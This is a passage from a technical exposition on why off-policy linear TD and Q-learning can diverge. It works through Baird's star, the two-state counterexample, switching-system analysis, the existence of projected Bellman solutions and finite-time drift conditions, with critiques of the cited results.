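The outer updates raise their target, γy, faster than they raise the outer estimates, x. For every 10 units that x gains, γy gains 11.88. Only the update at state 7 lowers y, and the error there is just a hundredth of y.

These two equations have a solution that grows at a rate of about 0.24 per unit of step size. With α = 0.01, the textbook's choice, the estimates eventually grow about elevenfold every thousand updates. The shared weight w₈ grows most and ends up about three times as large as each of w₁ to w₆, while w₇ drifts slowly in the opposite direction, at about a hundredth of the size of w₈. Under uniform sampling, the weights grow when γ exceeds 15/17, or about 0.88. At γ = 0.99, the star becomes stable only if state 7 receives more than about 86 per cent of the updates, compared with about 14 per cent under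 uniform sampling.

A Q-learning version of the star must estimate the values of both actions. One way to do this is to keep the eight weights above for the solid action and give the dashed action a separate table entry in each state. If the weights start at the textbook's values, which are 1 except for w₇ = 10, and every dashed entry starts at zero, the solid action has the higher estimate in all seven states. Its estimate stays higher along the mean path because the dashed entries lag behind a discounted average of the outer estimates. The maximum in the target therefore always selects the solid action, and the eight weights follow the same two equations as before. They change at a seventh of the speed, because Q-learning applies no importance ratio and the behaviour policy takes the solid action one time in seven. The maximum has no effect here, so the cause of divergence is the same as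 in policy evaluation.

### Refitting exactly instead of stepping

The weights can diverge even under projected value iteration, the form of dynamic programming that refits them completely at every round. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) gave a counterexample in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*. Divergence therefore does not require small steps, in which an update at one state disturbs the estimates at others.

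The usual version of their example uses the two states above, weighted equally. With γ = 0.9 and a starting value of θ = 1, the estimates are 1 and 2, and both targets are 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The least-squares fit minimises (θ − 1.8)² + (2θ − 1.8)², which gives θ = 5.4/5 = 1.08. For any γ, each round multiplies θ by 6γ/5, so θ diverges whenever γ exceeds 5/6. At γ = 0.9, θ is about 2,200 times its starting value after 100 rounds.

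The growth comes from the projection. Applying the Bellman operator reduced the largest estimate from 2 to 1.8, as a contraction should. The projection, which fits the estimates to these targets, then raised it to 2.16, more than reversing the reduction. The features force the estimate for state 2 to be twice that for state 1, so the best fit to two equal targets overshoots the one for state 2.

In this example, refitting and incremental updating diverge for the same sampling distributions, but this is not always so. Let c = ΦᵀDΦ and b = γΦᵀDPΦ, which are both numbers when there is a single weight. A refit multiplies the weight by b/c, and an averaged incremental update multiplies it by 1 − α(c − b). Refitting therefore converges if b lies between −c and c, while incremental updating with small steps requires only that b be less than c. The two cases from Lee and Lim described earlier illustrate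 this difference.

| Example | One exact refit multiplies the estimates by | One averaged update multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, features 1 and 2, equal sampling, γ = 0.9 | 1.08 | 1 + 0.2α |
| Lee and Lim, two states, features 1 and −10 | −4.03 | 1 − 10α |
| Lee and Lim, one state, feature 10 | 0.9 | 1 − 10α |
| Baird's star, γ = 0.99 | 0.99 after the first round | 1 + 0.24α in the fastest-growing direction |

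In the case with features 1 and −10, each refit flips the weight's sign and quadruples its magnitude, so repeated refitting diverges. An incremental update also moves the weight toward the refitted value but can stop near zero.

The one-state case has the same incremental multiplier and diverges only because its step is larger. If Lee and Lim had swapped the step sizes of the two cases, the results for incremental updating would have swapped too. Gradient descent on an ordinary squared loss also diverges when its steps are too large.

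With a single weight, then, small incremental steps converge whenever refitting does. The star problem shows that this fails with several weights. Its seven feature vectors are linearly independent, so its eight weights can match any seven targets exactly. The projection therefore leaves the targets unchanged, and refitting is ordinary value iteration. After the first round, every estimate is multiplied by 0.99 per round. Refitting therefore converges, but the incremental method diverges on the same problem at every step size.

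An identity from Lee and Lim helps explain this. The averaged incremental update equals α times the matrix ΦᵀDΦ times the difference between the refitted weights and the current ones, and the matrix scales some directions more than others. Along the star's growing path, refitting would raise the outer estimates and slightly lower the central one. That change is the sum of a part that moves all seven estimates the same way and a part that moves the centre against the rest. The incremental update carries out the common part 6.5 times as fast as the opposing part, so the central estimate rises instead of falling, which raises the targets of all the other states.

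Kang proves that holding the targets fixed until each fit is complete produces the same iterates as refitting. Freezing a copy of the weights, as target networks do, therefore does not by itself prevent divergence in the two-state example.

### Taking away one ingredient at a time

The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* give the usual rule that combining any two parts of the deadly triad is fine. The two-state example is small enough to check what happens when each part is removed, and how far each must be reduced to prevent divergence.

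The chain leaves state 1 after one step and never returns, so its long-run distribution has d₁ = 0. Under that distribution, the mean update at γ = 0.9 is −0.4θ, and the weight converges to zero. The data do not have to be perfectly on-policy for this. If a simulator restarts in state 1 after every L updates, then d₁ = 1/L. Each update at state 1 needs more than two updates at state 2 to outweigh it, so the mean update points towards zero for L = 4 or more, vanishes at L = 3 and points away from zero for shorter runs.

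Correcting only the targets is not enough to prevent divergence. The slides divide off-policy learning into two problems: which policy the targets follow and which states receive the updates. Importance ratios like those in the star example address the first. The two-state example has only one action, so its targets already follow the right policy, and the divergence comes entirely from the distribution of updates. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's 1997 paper, following a suggestion by Sutton, identified the same feature in earlier negative results, where states were sampled at frequencies unrelated to the system's dynamics.

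An algorithm can bootstrap less by using an n-step target, which adds n observed rewards to an estimate multiplied by γⁿ. In this example the rewards are zero and the later state is always state 2, so γⁿ replaces γ in the mean update. With equal sampling, the weight shrinks if γⁿ is below 5/6, which takes two steps at γ = 0.9 and 19 at γ = 0.99. Once γⁿ falls to 1/2 or below, which takes 7 steps at γ = 0.9 and 69 at γ = 0.99, no sampling distribution can make the weight diverge. With complete returns, the target is zero in both states and learning becomes ordinary regression. The general case is harder because, with several actions, an n-step return must also follow the target policy, or the algorithm must correct for the difference.

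The remaining factor is the approximation. A table gives each state its own entry. Each update to the entry for state 2 multiplies it by 1 − α(1 − γ), regardless of what happens in state 1, so it shrinks to zero. The entry for state 1 moves toward γ times the entry for state 2, so it goes to zero too. This holds for any sampling distribution that keeps visiting both states.

Richer features may not prevent divergence as a table does. If we add a second feature that equals 1 in both states, the two features can represent every possible value function, but under equal sampling at γ = 0.9 the mean path still spirals away from zero. If the second feature equals c instead of 1, the path is stable only when c² exceeds 2. Refitting converges for any nonzero c because the fit is exact. The incremental method depends on how an update at one state changes the estimate at the other, and rescaling a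 feature alters that without changing which functions the features can represent.

van Hasselt and colleagues tried a related modification. They replaced the estimate θφ(s) by θ(φ(s) + u), where u is a second number that the algorithm also learns, and sampled both states equally often. The estimates first grew as if they were diverging, then turned round and converged to zero. The calculation with the constant feature suggests why. An update changes u in proportion to θ, so as θ grows, u has the effect of an ever larger constant feature, until the system reaches the stable range. This model is no longer linear in its parameters, and none of the linear theory covers it directly.

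### How far the counterexamples reach

Each of these examples proves that a particular combination of features, dynamics and sampling leads to divergence, but not that off-policy sampling, bootstrapping and function approximation always diverge together. The two-state example is off-policy for every positive d₁, yet at γ = 0.9 it converges for all values up to 1/3. The features matter as much as the sampling. If the feature of state 2 is φ instead of 2, an update at state 1 moves the weight by (γφ − 1)θ. With φ = 1.1 and γ = 0.9, the factor γφ − 1 is slightly negative, and no sampling distribution produces divergence. Divergence requires that updates bootstrap from states whose estimates respond more strongly to the shared weights, by enough to outweigh the discount, and that those states are updated too rarely.

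Researchers disagree about how often real problems meet that description. Van Hasselt and colleagues call the known linear examples "typically contrived". Kang says the two-state case is not a pathological construction, and cites 2021 experiments by Wang and colleagues in which the same behaviour appeared with neural networks. Kang also describes an application in economics where it could arise. The data come from people choosing freely among several actions, while the estimates concern a policy that always takes one fixed reference action, so the distribution of the data generally differs from the policy's. This is a real method that lacks the on-policy guarantee, but the example does not show that it diverges on real data.

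The broadest experimental evidence comes from van Hasselt and colleagues, but it concerns neural networks and so bears on linear Q-learning only by analogy. They trained variants of the deep Q-network, which replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network, on 57 Atari games, with 336 settings per game and three runs per setting. The discount factor was 0.99 and rewards lay between −1 and 1, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. They called it soft divergence when an estimate exceeded this bound, which happened in 61 per cent of the runs that used the plain Q-learning target. Estimates often passed a million but usually came back below 100, and no run diverged without limit.

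That last result was judged by whether any run produced an invalid floating-point number within about 20 million frames, and a slowly growing estimate could also pass that test. Still, the linear examples give little reason to expect that estimates would come back to plausible values, as they did here. This behavior resembles that of the modified two-state example with its extra parameter.

Two of the trends agree with the linear arithmetic. Soft divergence became rarer when the targets included more observed rewards before bootstrapping, and more common when the algorithm strongly favoured transitions with large errors, which shifts the sampling distribution further from the on-policy one. Van Hasselt and colleagues expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less, but the larger networks were less stable. The constant-feature example shows that this is at least possible,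 because the ability to represent more functions does not by itself make the updates at different states independent.

All the linear examples also keep the sampling distribution fixed while the weights grow. If the behaviour policy depends on the current weights, their growth changes the data, and the calculations above no longer apply directly. Gordon proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that the weights of SARSA(0), an on-policy relative of Q-learning, may oscillate forever but must end up in a bounded region.

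## What the maximum over actions adds

In every counterexample so far, the targets followed a single policy, either because there was only one action or because the maximum always selected the same one, as in the Q-learning version of Baird's star. A single matrix then describes the mean update. If that matrix is invertible, the projected Bellman equation has exactly one solution whatever the rewards are, though the weights may not reach it. When the maximum selects different actions for different weights, the equation can have two solutions or none, and changing only the rewards can switch a problem between these two cases.

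### One linear piece for each greedy policy

Suppose the behaviour policy is fixed, so that D does not depend on the weights. For a deterministic policy π, let Π^π be the matrix that picks out, in each state, the value of the action that π chooses. (The superscript distinguishes it from the projection Π.) Wherever π is the greedy policy for θ, V_θ equals Π^πΦθ, and the mean update is

g(θ) = ΦᵀDR + A_πθ, where A_π = ΦᵀD(γPΠ^π − I)Φ

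This is linear apart from a constant, but the matrix changes when the greedy policy does. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change the greedy actions, so the weights for which a given policy is greedy form a cone from the origin. A problem with |S| states and |A| actions has |A| to the power |S| deterministic policies, although with few features many of them are not greedy for any weights. With a single feature there are at most two regions, the positive and the negative weights. At a boundary the competing actions have equal values, so g is continuous there, but its slope jumps.

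The smallest case has one state and two actions that both lead back to it. Let the features be 1 for action 1 and 2 for action 2, with γ = 0.9 and half of the updates going to each action. Then

g(θ) = ½r₁ + r₂ + 1.35V_θ − 2.5θ

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards. For positive θ the maximum is 2θ and the slope of g is +0.2. For negative θ the maximum is θ, because −1 is larger than −2, and the slope is −1.15. The positive side therefore behaves like the diverging two-state example, with the same growth rate, and the negative side is stable.

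### A linear system that switches

Although g is not linear, the difference between its values at two weight vectors still has a linear form. Lee and Lim build their analysis on the following identity. For any θ and θ̄ there is a policy μ, possibly a random one, such that

V_θ − V_θ̄ = Π^μΦ(θ − θ̄)

where Π^μ averages the action values in each state with the probabilities that μ gives to the actions.

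The proof treats one state at a time. Let e(a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ(θ − θ̄) be the change in the estimate for action a, and let y = V_θ(s) − V_θ̄(s) be the change in the maximum. Each action's value under θ is its value under θ̄ plus e(a), so the new maximum is at most the old one plus the largest e(a). The action that was best under θ̄ is still available, and its value has changed by at least the smallest e(a), so the new maximum is at least the old one plus the smallest e(a). Hence y lies between the smallest and the largest change, and some λ between 0 and 1 satisfies

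y = λ max e(a) + (1 − λ) min e(a)

With probability λ, let μ take the action with the largest change, and otherwise the action with the smallest change. Doing this in every state gives the identity.

In the one-state example, take θ = 1 and θ̄ = −1. The maxima are 2 and −1, so y = 3. The two action values change by 2 and 4, so λ = 1/2. The policy μ depends on both weights and is greedy for neither.

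Substituting the identity into the mean update gives g(θ) − g(θ̄) = A_μ(θ − θ̄), where A_μ is A_π with μ in place of π. If θ⋆ solves the projected Bellman equation, the error x_k = θ_k − θ⋆ of the averaged algorithm obeys

x_{k+1} = (I + αA_μ)x_k, with a new μ at each step

This holds exactly, no matter how far the weights are from θ⋆. Each A_μ is a weighted average of the matrices for deterministic policies, so a finite list of matrices determines all possible behaviour.

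Checking the matrices one at a time is not enough to establish convergence, as Lim and Lee (2025) stress in *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning*. A standard example is a pair of matrices, one mapping (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 0) and the other mapping it to (0, 2x₁). Applying either matrix twice gives zero, but alternating them multiplies a component by 4 every two steps. Proofs therefore need to bound products of the matrices in any order, and the joint spectral radius measures how fast those products can grow.

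A worst-case bound of this kind can also be too pessimistic. Lee and Lim give an example with one state, two actions, zero rewards and features 1 and −2. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.9 and 90 per cent of the updates on action 1, the averaged algorithm multiplies a positive weight by 0.397 and a negative one by −1.304. The second multiplier would make the weight diverge if it were repeated, but it applies at most once, because it makes the weight positive. Every later step multiplies the weight by 0.397, so the algorithm converges from any starting weight.

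### Why neither norm works for both operators

The stability proof for on-policy TD learning relied on the D-weighted norm. With a maximum over actions, the Bellman operator F can expand distances in that norm, even before projection.

The example again has one state, now with two actions that lead back to it, and the first action receives 90 per cent of the updates. The Q-functions (0, 0) and (0, 1) differ only in the rarely sampled second entry, so their D-weighted distance is √0.1, or about 0.32. Their maxima differ by 1, so with γ = 0.9, both entries differ by 0.9 after F is applied. The D-weighted distance is then also 0.9, nearly three times what it was. In general, F can multiply the distance by as much as γ/√d_min, because the norm gives little weight to a rarely sampled pair while the maximum may depend on that pair alone.

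On-policy sampling removes this problem for TD learning but not for Q-learning. By the identity above, the sampling distribution would have to be stationary under every policy μ that can arise when comparing two weight vectors, and in general no distribution satisfies this. Even data from the optimal policy would not be enough, because μ can differ from the optimal policy when θ is far from θ⋆.

F is a contraction in the maximum norm, but the projection can undo this, as it did when refitting diverged on the two-state example. *Limiting Extrapolation in Linear Approximate Value Iteration*, by Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, studies refitting with linear features and also describes the combination of F and the projection as possibly expansive. A table avoids this problem because its projection changes nothing. Binning, where each feature marks one group of state-action pairs, also avoids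 it because the fit is an average within each group, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in the group.

An operator that expands distances in one norm may still contract them in another. Table-based Q-learning converges even though F can expand distances in the D-weighted norm. For general features, there is no guarantee of contraction in any norm.

### One weight with one, two or no solutions

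Mehta and Meyn (2026) show in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* how much can go wrong with a single weight and a fixed behaviour policy. They minimise costs, and the following account translates their example into rewards. The feature φ is never negative. The data come from one long trajectory in its steady state, and E denotes an average over those data. Let φ′_max and φ′_min be the largest and smallest features among the actions in the next state. Then

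g(θ) = E[φr] + (γE[φφ′_max] − E[φ²])θ for θ ≥ 0

g(θ) = E[φr] + (γE[φφ′_min] − E[φ²])θ for θ < 0

The second slope is always negative, because the smallest next feature is at most φ′, the feature of the action the behaviour policy takes next, and E[φφ′] is at most E[φ²] by the on-policy argument. That argument does not apply to the first slope, since φ′_max can exceed φ′. There are three cases, depending on the signs of the first slope and of E[φr], which is the value of g at zero.

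If γE[φφ′_max] < E[φ²], both slopes are negative, so the mean update decreases everywhere and crosses zero once. That crossing is the only solution, and the mean path converges to it from any start.

If γE[φφ′_max] > E[φ²] and E[φr] < 0, the graph of g is a V whose lowest point lies below zero, so it crosses zero twice. The negative solution attracts the weights on both sides of it, while the positive solution repels them, so a path that starts above the positive solution grows without bound.

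If γE[φφ′_max] > E[φ²] and E[φr] > 0, the whole V lies above zero, so there is no solution and the mean path grows without bound from every starting weight.

A fixed target policy could not produce the last two cases, because its mean update is a straight line, and a straight line with a nonzero slope crosses zero exactly once. Mehta and Meyn's proposition, as printed, reverses the signs of the average cost for these two cases, but their formula for the mean update and their plots agree with the signs given here.

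In the plots, each new value of the state x is half the old one plus standard normal noise. The behaviour policy chooses action 0 or action 1 with equal probability, and the action has no effect on the next state. The reward is −x² for action 0 and −x² − w for action 1. The feature is an offset plus σ(shift − x) for action 0 and σ(x) for action 1, where σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ). The discount factor is 0.9. The table gives the parameters of each plot and the approximate averages that follow from them.

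| Offset | Shift | w | γE[φφ′_max] | E[φ²] | E[φr] | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −10 | 1 | 0.147 | 0.156 | −0.65 | one, at −5.0 |
| 1 | −1 | 10 | 1.068 | 1.032 | −3.75 | −6.0 (attracting) and about 105 (repelling) |
| 1 | −1 | −10 | 1.068 | 1.032 | 1.25 | none |

The last two rows differ only in the reward for action 1. As w falls, the two solutions move towards zero, and they disappear at about w = −5. In the last row, the average rewards are positive and push the weight up. Once the weight is positive, the maximum always selects action 0, which has the larger feature. The targets then rise faster than the estimates, as in the two-state example.

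The attracting solution in the second row gives a poor policy. Its weight is negative, so the greedy policy chooses the action with the smaller feature, which is action 1 in every state. That action carries an extra penalty of 10 each time and brings no benefit.

The one-state example has the same defect even when the features can represent the optimal values, which they cannot do in these plots. Suppose the rewards are r₁ = −0.8 and r₂ = 0.2. Always taking action 2 is then optimal, and θ = 1 exactly represents the true action values, 1 and 2. The constant term in g is −0.2, so the slopes computed earlier give one solution at θ = 1 and another at about −0.17. The correct solution, θ = 1, is repelling. A mean path that starts just below it ends at about −0.17, where action 1 looks better, and one that starts just above it diverges.

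### When a solution is known to exist

De Farias and Van Roy (2000) showed in *Approximate value iteration with randomized policies* that projected value iteration may have no fixed point, but has at least one when the policies belong to a certain randomised class. As Meyn explains, their equation replaces the hard optimum over actions with a soft one. The targets average over next actions under a randomised policy, which favours better actions and whose probabilities vary smoothly with the weights. The same policy also generates the data.

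The on-policy inequality shows why such an equation has a solution. For each θ the data and the targets follow one policy, so

θᵀg(θ) ≤ −(1 − γ)‖Φθ‖²_D + ‖Φθ‖_D ‖R‖_D

The right side is negative when ‖Φθ‖_D exceeds ‖R‖_D/(1 − γ). If the policy keeps exploring enough, the mean update therefore points inwards on every sufficiently large sphere around the origin. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous mean update with this property must be zero somewhere inside the sphere. The argument does not rule out several solutions, and it does not cover a fixed behaviour policy combined with a true maximum, the setting in which Mehta and Meyn's third case has no solution.

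Lim and Lee give two sufficient conditions for that setting. The first requires every diagonal entry of A_π to be negative and larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, for every policy π that is greedy for some weight vector. A small step θ + αg(θ) then brings any two weight vectors closer together, measured by their largest difference in any one weight. By the switching identity, this holds even when the two vectors have different greedy policies. A map that contracts distances has exactly one fixed point, so the projected Bellman equation has exactly one solution. For independent samples and suitably decaying steps, Lim and Lee prove that linear Q-learning converges to this solution with probability one, but they don't give a rate.

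A table satisfies this condition whenever every state-action pair has positive frequency, because the diagonal entry outweighs the rest of its row by d(s,a)(1 − γ). With a single weight there are no other entries, so the condition only requires both slopes to be negative, which is Mehta and Meyn's first case. The condition becomes harder to satisfy as the number of features grows, because the diagonal has to outweigh more entries in each row. It also depends on how the features are scaled.

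Lim and Lee's second condition directly requires refitting to be a contraction in the maximum norm, meaning that the matrix γΠPΠ^π has maximum norm below 1, with the same bound for every relevant π. This condition also guarantees exactly one solution, and projected value iteration converges to it. Lim and Lee note that it is hard to tell in practice when the condition holds.

When more than one action is available, Q-learning can also be stable where refitting is not, and vice versa. Lim and Lee construct an example of each, with two states, two actions and two features. In the first, every A_π satisfies the row condition and Q-learning converges to about (−0.67, −1.76). Repeated refitting does not converge, because near that solution it multiplies the error in some direction by about 1.08 per round. In the second, refitting contracts and converges to about (−1.26, 0.89), but the matrix that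 governs Q-learning at that point is unstable.

A third example has two solutions under a fixed behaviour policy, at about (−1.26, −0.27) and (−0.45, 0.98). The second solution's greedy policy is optimal, and the first's earns less. Q-learning still converges to the first from nearby starting points, because the row condition holds locally there. The condition has to hold across all the regions to rule this out.

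It also matters whether the mean update is continuous. Lim and Lee describe a one-state problem in which both the behaviour and the targets follow an ε-greedy policy, which takes the action that currently looks best except for a fraction ε of the time. When a different action starts to look best, the policy changes abruptly, and so does the mean update, which can then go from positive to negative without being zero. Depending on ε, the problem has no solution, one or several, even though the row condition holds.

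### Without a solution, no step-size schedule converges

If the projected Bellman equation has no solution, linear Q-learning cannot converge under any schedule of bounded step sizes that is fixed in advance and has an infinite sum. Suppose the weights did converge to some θ̄. The total change θ_n − θ_0 is the sum of the updates, each multiplied by its step size. This change stays bounded, so dividing it by the sum of the step sizes so far gives a ratio that tends to zero. The ratio is also a weighted average of the updates. The noise in this average vanishes, and the mean updates approach g(θ̄) because g is continuous, so the ratio also tends to g(θ̄). Hence g(θ̄) = 0, which makes θ̄ a solution and contradicts the assumption that none exists.

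Meyn notes that the same restriction applies with a target network, so if the step sizes vanish and the algorithm converges, its limit must still solve the projected Bellman equation. Step sizes with a finite sum are an exception only because they shrink too fast for the weights to keep moving, and the point where the weights stop then depends on their starting values and the step-size schedule.

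In Mehta and Meyn's third case, the mean update is at least 1.25 at every weight, so slower steps only delay the weight's growth. With the same features and rewards but a behaviour policy that stays close to greedy for the current weights, there is a single solution, and the mean path converges to it.

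## Conditions under which the unmodified algorithm converges at a known rate

On-policy TD learning converges because an inequality ensures that the mean update points towards the solution from every starting weight. Unmodified linear Q-learning with a fixed behaviour policy has a finite-time bound when the policy, features and discount factor together satisfy a similar inequality. This requirement is so strict that even tabular Q-learning fails it at commonly used discount factors. A 2026 condition based on matrix products covers tabular Q-learning but is harder to check.

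### The drift inequality with a maximum in the target

Let the data come from one long trajectory under the behaviour policy, and let E denote an average over its steady state. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that every nonzero θ satisfies

γ² E[max (φ(s,a)ᵀθ)²] < E[(φ(s,a)ᵀθ)²]

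The maximum on the left runs over all actions in state s, and a on the right is the action the behaviour policy takes. Both sides scale with the squared length of θ, so it is enough to consider vectors of length 1. The gap between the two sides has a smallest value κ > 0 over those vectors, so the gap for a general θ is at least κ‖θ‖².

To see why this gives stability, take two weight vectors θ and θ̄ and write x for their difference. The definition of the mean update gives

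xᵀ(g(θ) − g(θ̄)) = γE[φ(s,a)ᵀx (V_θ(s′) − V_θ̄(s′))] − E[(φ(s,a)ᵀx)²]

The maximum over actions cannot change by more than the largest change in any single action's estimate, so |V_θ(s′) − V_θ̄(s′)| is at most the largest |φ(s′,a′)ᵀx|. Let u² = E[(φ(s,a)ᵀx)²] and w² = γ²E[max (φ(s′,a′)ᵀx)²]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first term on the right is at most uw. In steady state s′ has the same distribution as s, so w² equals the left side of the condition with x in place of θ, and w² ≤ u² − κ‖x‖². Since uw never exceeds (u² + w²)/2,

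xᵀ(g(θ) − g(θ̄)) ≤ uw − u² ≤ (w² − u²)/2 ≤ −(κ/2)‖x‖²

Any two mean paths therefore approach each other exponentially fast, and the projected Bellman equation has exactly one solution θ⋆. Setting θ̄ = θ⋆ gives a drift condition with constant κ/2.

As with TD learning, the proof requires stationary data, so it does not cover a simulator that keeps restarting in chosen states. With a single action, the two expectations are equal and the condition reduces to γ < 1. The result then reduces to the on-policy TD theorem, except that the drift constant is (1 − γ²)ω/2 instead of (1 − γ)ω, which is half a per cent smaller at γ = 0.99.

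The older convergence theorem in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, by Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, rests on a stronger requirement. For some η > 0, all weight vectors θ and all vectors v have to satisfy

E[(φ(s,a)ᵀv)²] ≥ 2(1 + η)γ² E[(φ(s,a_θ)ᵀv)²]

where a_θ is the greedy action for θ. The published 2008 version lacked the factor 2, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues pointed out, and a corrected version dated 2026 includes it. The factor comes from a step in which the proof separates the state-action pairs with positive φᵀx from the rest and applies Cauchy–Schwarz to each group. It is costly. With one action the condition requires γ below 0.71, although TD learning converges for every γ below 1.

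Chen, Zhang and colleagues state that neither condition implies the other, but the corrected 2008 condition implies their 2019 condition. Setting v = θ in the inequality above, first with the greedy action for θ and then with the greedy action for −θ, bounds the average square of the largest estimate in each state and then that of the smallest. The largest squared estimate in a state is one of these two squares, so it is at most their sum, and adding the two inequalities gives the 2019 condition. On finite problems, the 2019 theorem therefore gives a rate wherever the 2008 theorem gives convergence with probability one. The 2008 theorem also covers infinite state spaces, which the 2019 theorem does not.

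### From the drift to a rate

On a single trajectory, an update is a biased sample of the mean update given the recent past. Chen, Zhang and colleagues handle this bias as Srikant and Ying did for TD learning, by conditioning on the trajectory up to one mixing time earlier. The maximum makes the Q-learning update nonlinear, but the proof only requires that the update change gradually with the weights. If feature vectors have length at most 1, changing the weights by x changes an update by at most (1 + γ)‖x‖. If rewards also lie between 0 and r_max, an update at weights θ has length at most M(‖θ‖ + 1), where M = 1 + γ + r_max. Over a stretch in which the step sizes sum to at most 1/(4M), the weights then move by at most 4M(‖θ‖ + 1) times that sum, where θ is now the weight vector at the end of the stretch.

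Now expand the squared distance to θ⋆ after one step of constant size α, writing x for the current error. The drift removes κα‖x‖². Two things work against it, the squared length of the update and the bias from incomplete mixing, and together they add at most

114M²α²t_α ( ‖x‖² + (‖θ⋆‖ + 1)² )

in expectation. Here t_α is the number of steps after which the chain is within α/(2M) of its steady state. If αt_α ≤ κ/(228M²), the part proportional to ‖x‖² uses up no more than half of the drift. Repeating the inequality gives, for k ≥ t_α,

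E‖θ_k − θ⋆‖² ≤ C₀(1 − κα/2)^(k−t_α) + 228M²(‖θ⋆‖ + 1)² αt_α/κ

with C₀ = (‖θ₀‖ + ‖θ₀ − θ⋆‖ + 1)². The bound has the usual starting-point term and noise floor, and it requires no weight projection and no prior bound on the weights.

The theorem's constants are poor. At the largest step size it allows, the noise term equals (‖θ⋆‖ + 1)², which is more than the squared error from leaving every weight at zero. The bound becomes informative only for considerably smaller steps. For a table with ten equally visited states, two equally likely actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.5, κ = (0.5 − 0.25)/10 = 0.025 and M = 2.5. Then αt_α must stay below about 0.0000175, and the starting-point term takes at least three million updates to halve. In practice, table-based Q-learning would solve such a problem in far fewer updates.

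With steps α/(k + h), the mean squared error falls as log(k)/k if α exceeds 2/κ. For a smaller α, the exponent of k in the denominator drops from 1 to κα/2. The offset h must also exceed roughly 456M²/κ² times the mixing time, or 4.6 million mixing times in the ten-state example, because the early steps must satisfy much the same restriction as a constant step. With steps α/(k + h)ᶻ and z between 0 and 1, the error falls as log(k)/kᶻ for any positive α, again with a suitable h. The logarithm in these rates comes from the mixing time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues recommend z close to 1 when the user has no good estimate of the drift.

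Xu and Gu (2019), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Learning with Neural Network Function Approximation*, credit Zou and colleagues with an earlier finite-time rate of 1/T for linear Q-learning, obtained by extending Bhandari and colleagues' projection-based analysis. Xu and Gu apply the same kind of drift condition to wide neural networks, so the behaviour policy is still restricted even with this richer function class. The network's gradients at its random starting weights replace the features, and the algorithm keeps the weights in a ball around the starting point. They obtain a rate of 1/√T, up to an approximation error.

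### How much the drift condition excludes

With table features, θ can be 1 for one pair (s,a) and 0 elsewhere. The largest squared estimate in state s is then 1 whatever the agent does, while the behaviour policy picks action a only with probability π_b(a|s). If μ(s) is the share of time spent in state s, the condition reads γ²μ(s) < μ(s)π_b(a|s), or

γ² < π_b(a|s) for every state and action

A behaviour policy's action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/|A|, and no policy satisfies the condition once γ² reaches 1/|A|. A uniform policy is the best choice and allows γ up to 0.71 with two actions and 0.32 with ten. The condition of Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro allows γ up to only 0.5 and 0.22 in the same cases. Tabular Q-learning converges for every γ below 1.

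The same limit applies when each action has its own weights on a shared vector ψ(s) of state features, which is a very common design. If only the weights of action a are nonzero, and we call them v, the condition becomes γ²E[(ψ(s)ᵀv)²] < E[π_b(a|s)(ψ(s)ᵀv)²]. Summing this over the actions, with the same v each time, gives γ²|A| < 1 again, regardless of the number of state features.

At γ = 0.99, the average squared estimate for the action taken must be more than 98 per cent of the average largest squared estimate in the state, for every function the features can represent. A single feature equal to 1 for one action and 1.01 for the other meets this condition under a uniform behaviour policy, since the ratio of the two averages is 0.990. But this feature fixes the gap between the two estimates at one per cent of their size, so there is nothing about the gap left to learn.

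Chen, Clarke and Maguluri, who had all co-authored the 2019 theorem, later called conditions of this kind "highly artificial, highly restrictive" and impossible to satisfy unless the discount factor is extremely small. Their main evidence is the table calculation for the 2008 condition. They add that it is unclear whether even the optimal policy would qualify as a behaviour policy.

Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro acknowledge in their corrected version that the condition "will seldom be met in practice". They note that if the feature vectors in a state have the same length for every action, it can hold only for γ below 0.71. They respond that the condition is only sufficient and is still useful qualitatively, because it shows that data from one policy support conclusions about distant greedy policies when γ is small, but only about nearby ones as γ approaches 1. This reading seems right, but it also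 explains why the condition fails so often, since a fixed behaviour policy has to be close to the greedy policies of all weight vectors at once. Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro suggest restricting the maximum to policies near the behaviour policy, but they do not prove that the resulting algorithm converges.

The 2019 condition can hold at moderate discount factors for any linearly independent features. Suppose the behaviour policy gives every action at least probability p in every state. The largest squared estimate in a state is at most the sum of the squares over actions, which is at most 1/p times their average under the behaviour policy. The condition therefore holds whenever γ² < p. For example, two equally likely actions give p = 0.5, so convergence is guaranteed at γ = 0.7.

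The same assumption repairs the mismatch of norms described earlier. On stationary data, F stretches D-weighted distances by at most γ/√p, which is now below 1, and the projection never stretches them. The Pythagoras argument for TD learning then carries over and gives

‖Q⋆ − Φθ⋆‖_D ≤ ‖Q⋆ − ΠQ⋆‖_D / √(1 − γ²/p)

With two equally likely actions and γ = 0.6, the limit is at most 1.9 times as far from Q⋆ as the best fit.

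With a single feature, the 2019 condition always holds for the behaviour policy that takes the action with the largest squared feature in every state, because this choice makes the two expectations equal. In the one-state example with features 1 and 2 and rewards −0.8 and 0.2, this policy always takes action 2. The misleading solution at −0.17 disappears, and the mean path converges to the correct weight, 1, from any start. However, because the policy never tries action 1, the mean path would converge to the same weight even if action 1 had the better reward.

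Chen, Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they call their condition "almost necessary" in the one-feature case. They prove that, apart from borderline cases, the mean path converges from every starting point if and only if both slopes of g are negative, and that their condition makes both slopes negative. But both slopes can also be negative when the condition fails. In the one-state example with equal sampling, the condition requires 4γ² < 2.5, or γ < 0.79, while both slopes are negative up to γ = 0.83. The gap is wider in Mehta and Meyn's first case, where the condition holds up to about γ = 0.72 and the mean path converges up to about γ = 0.95.

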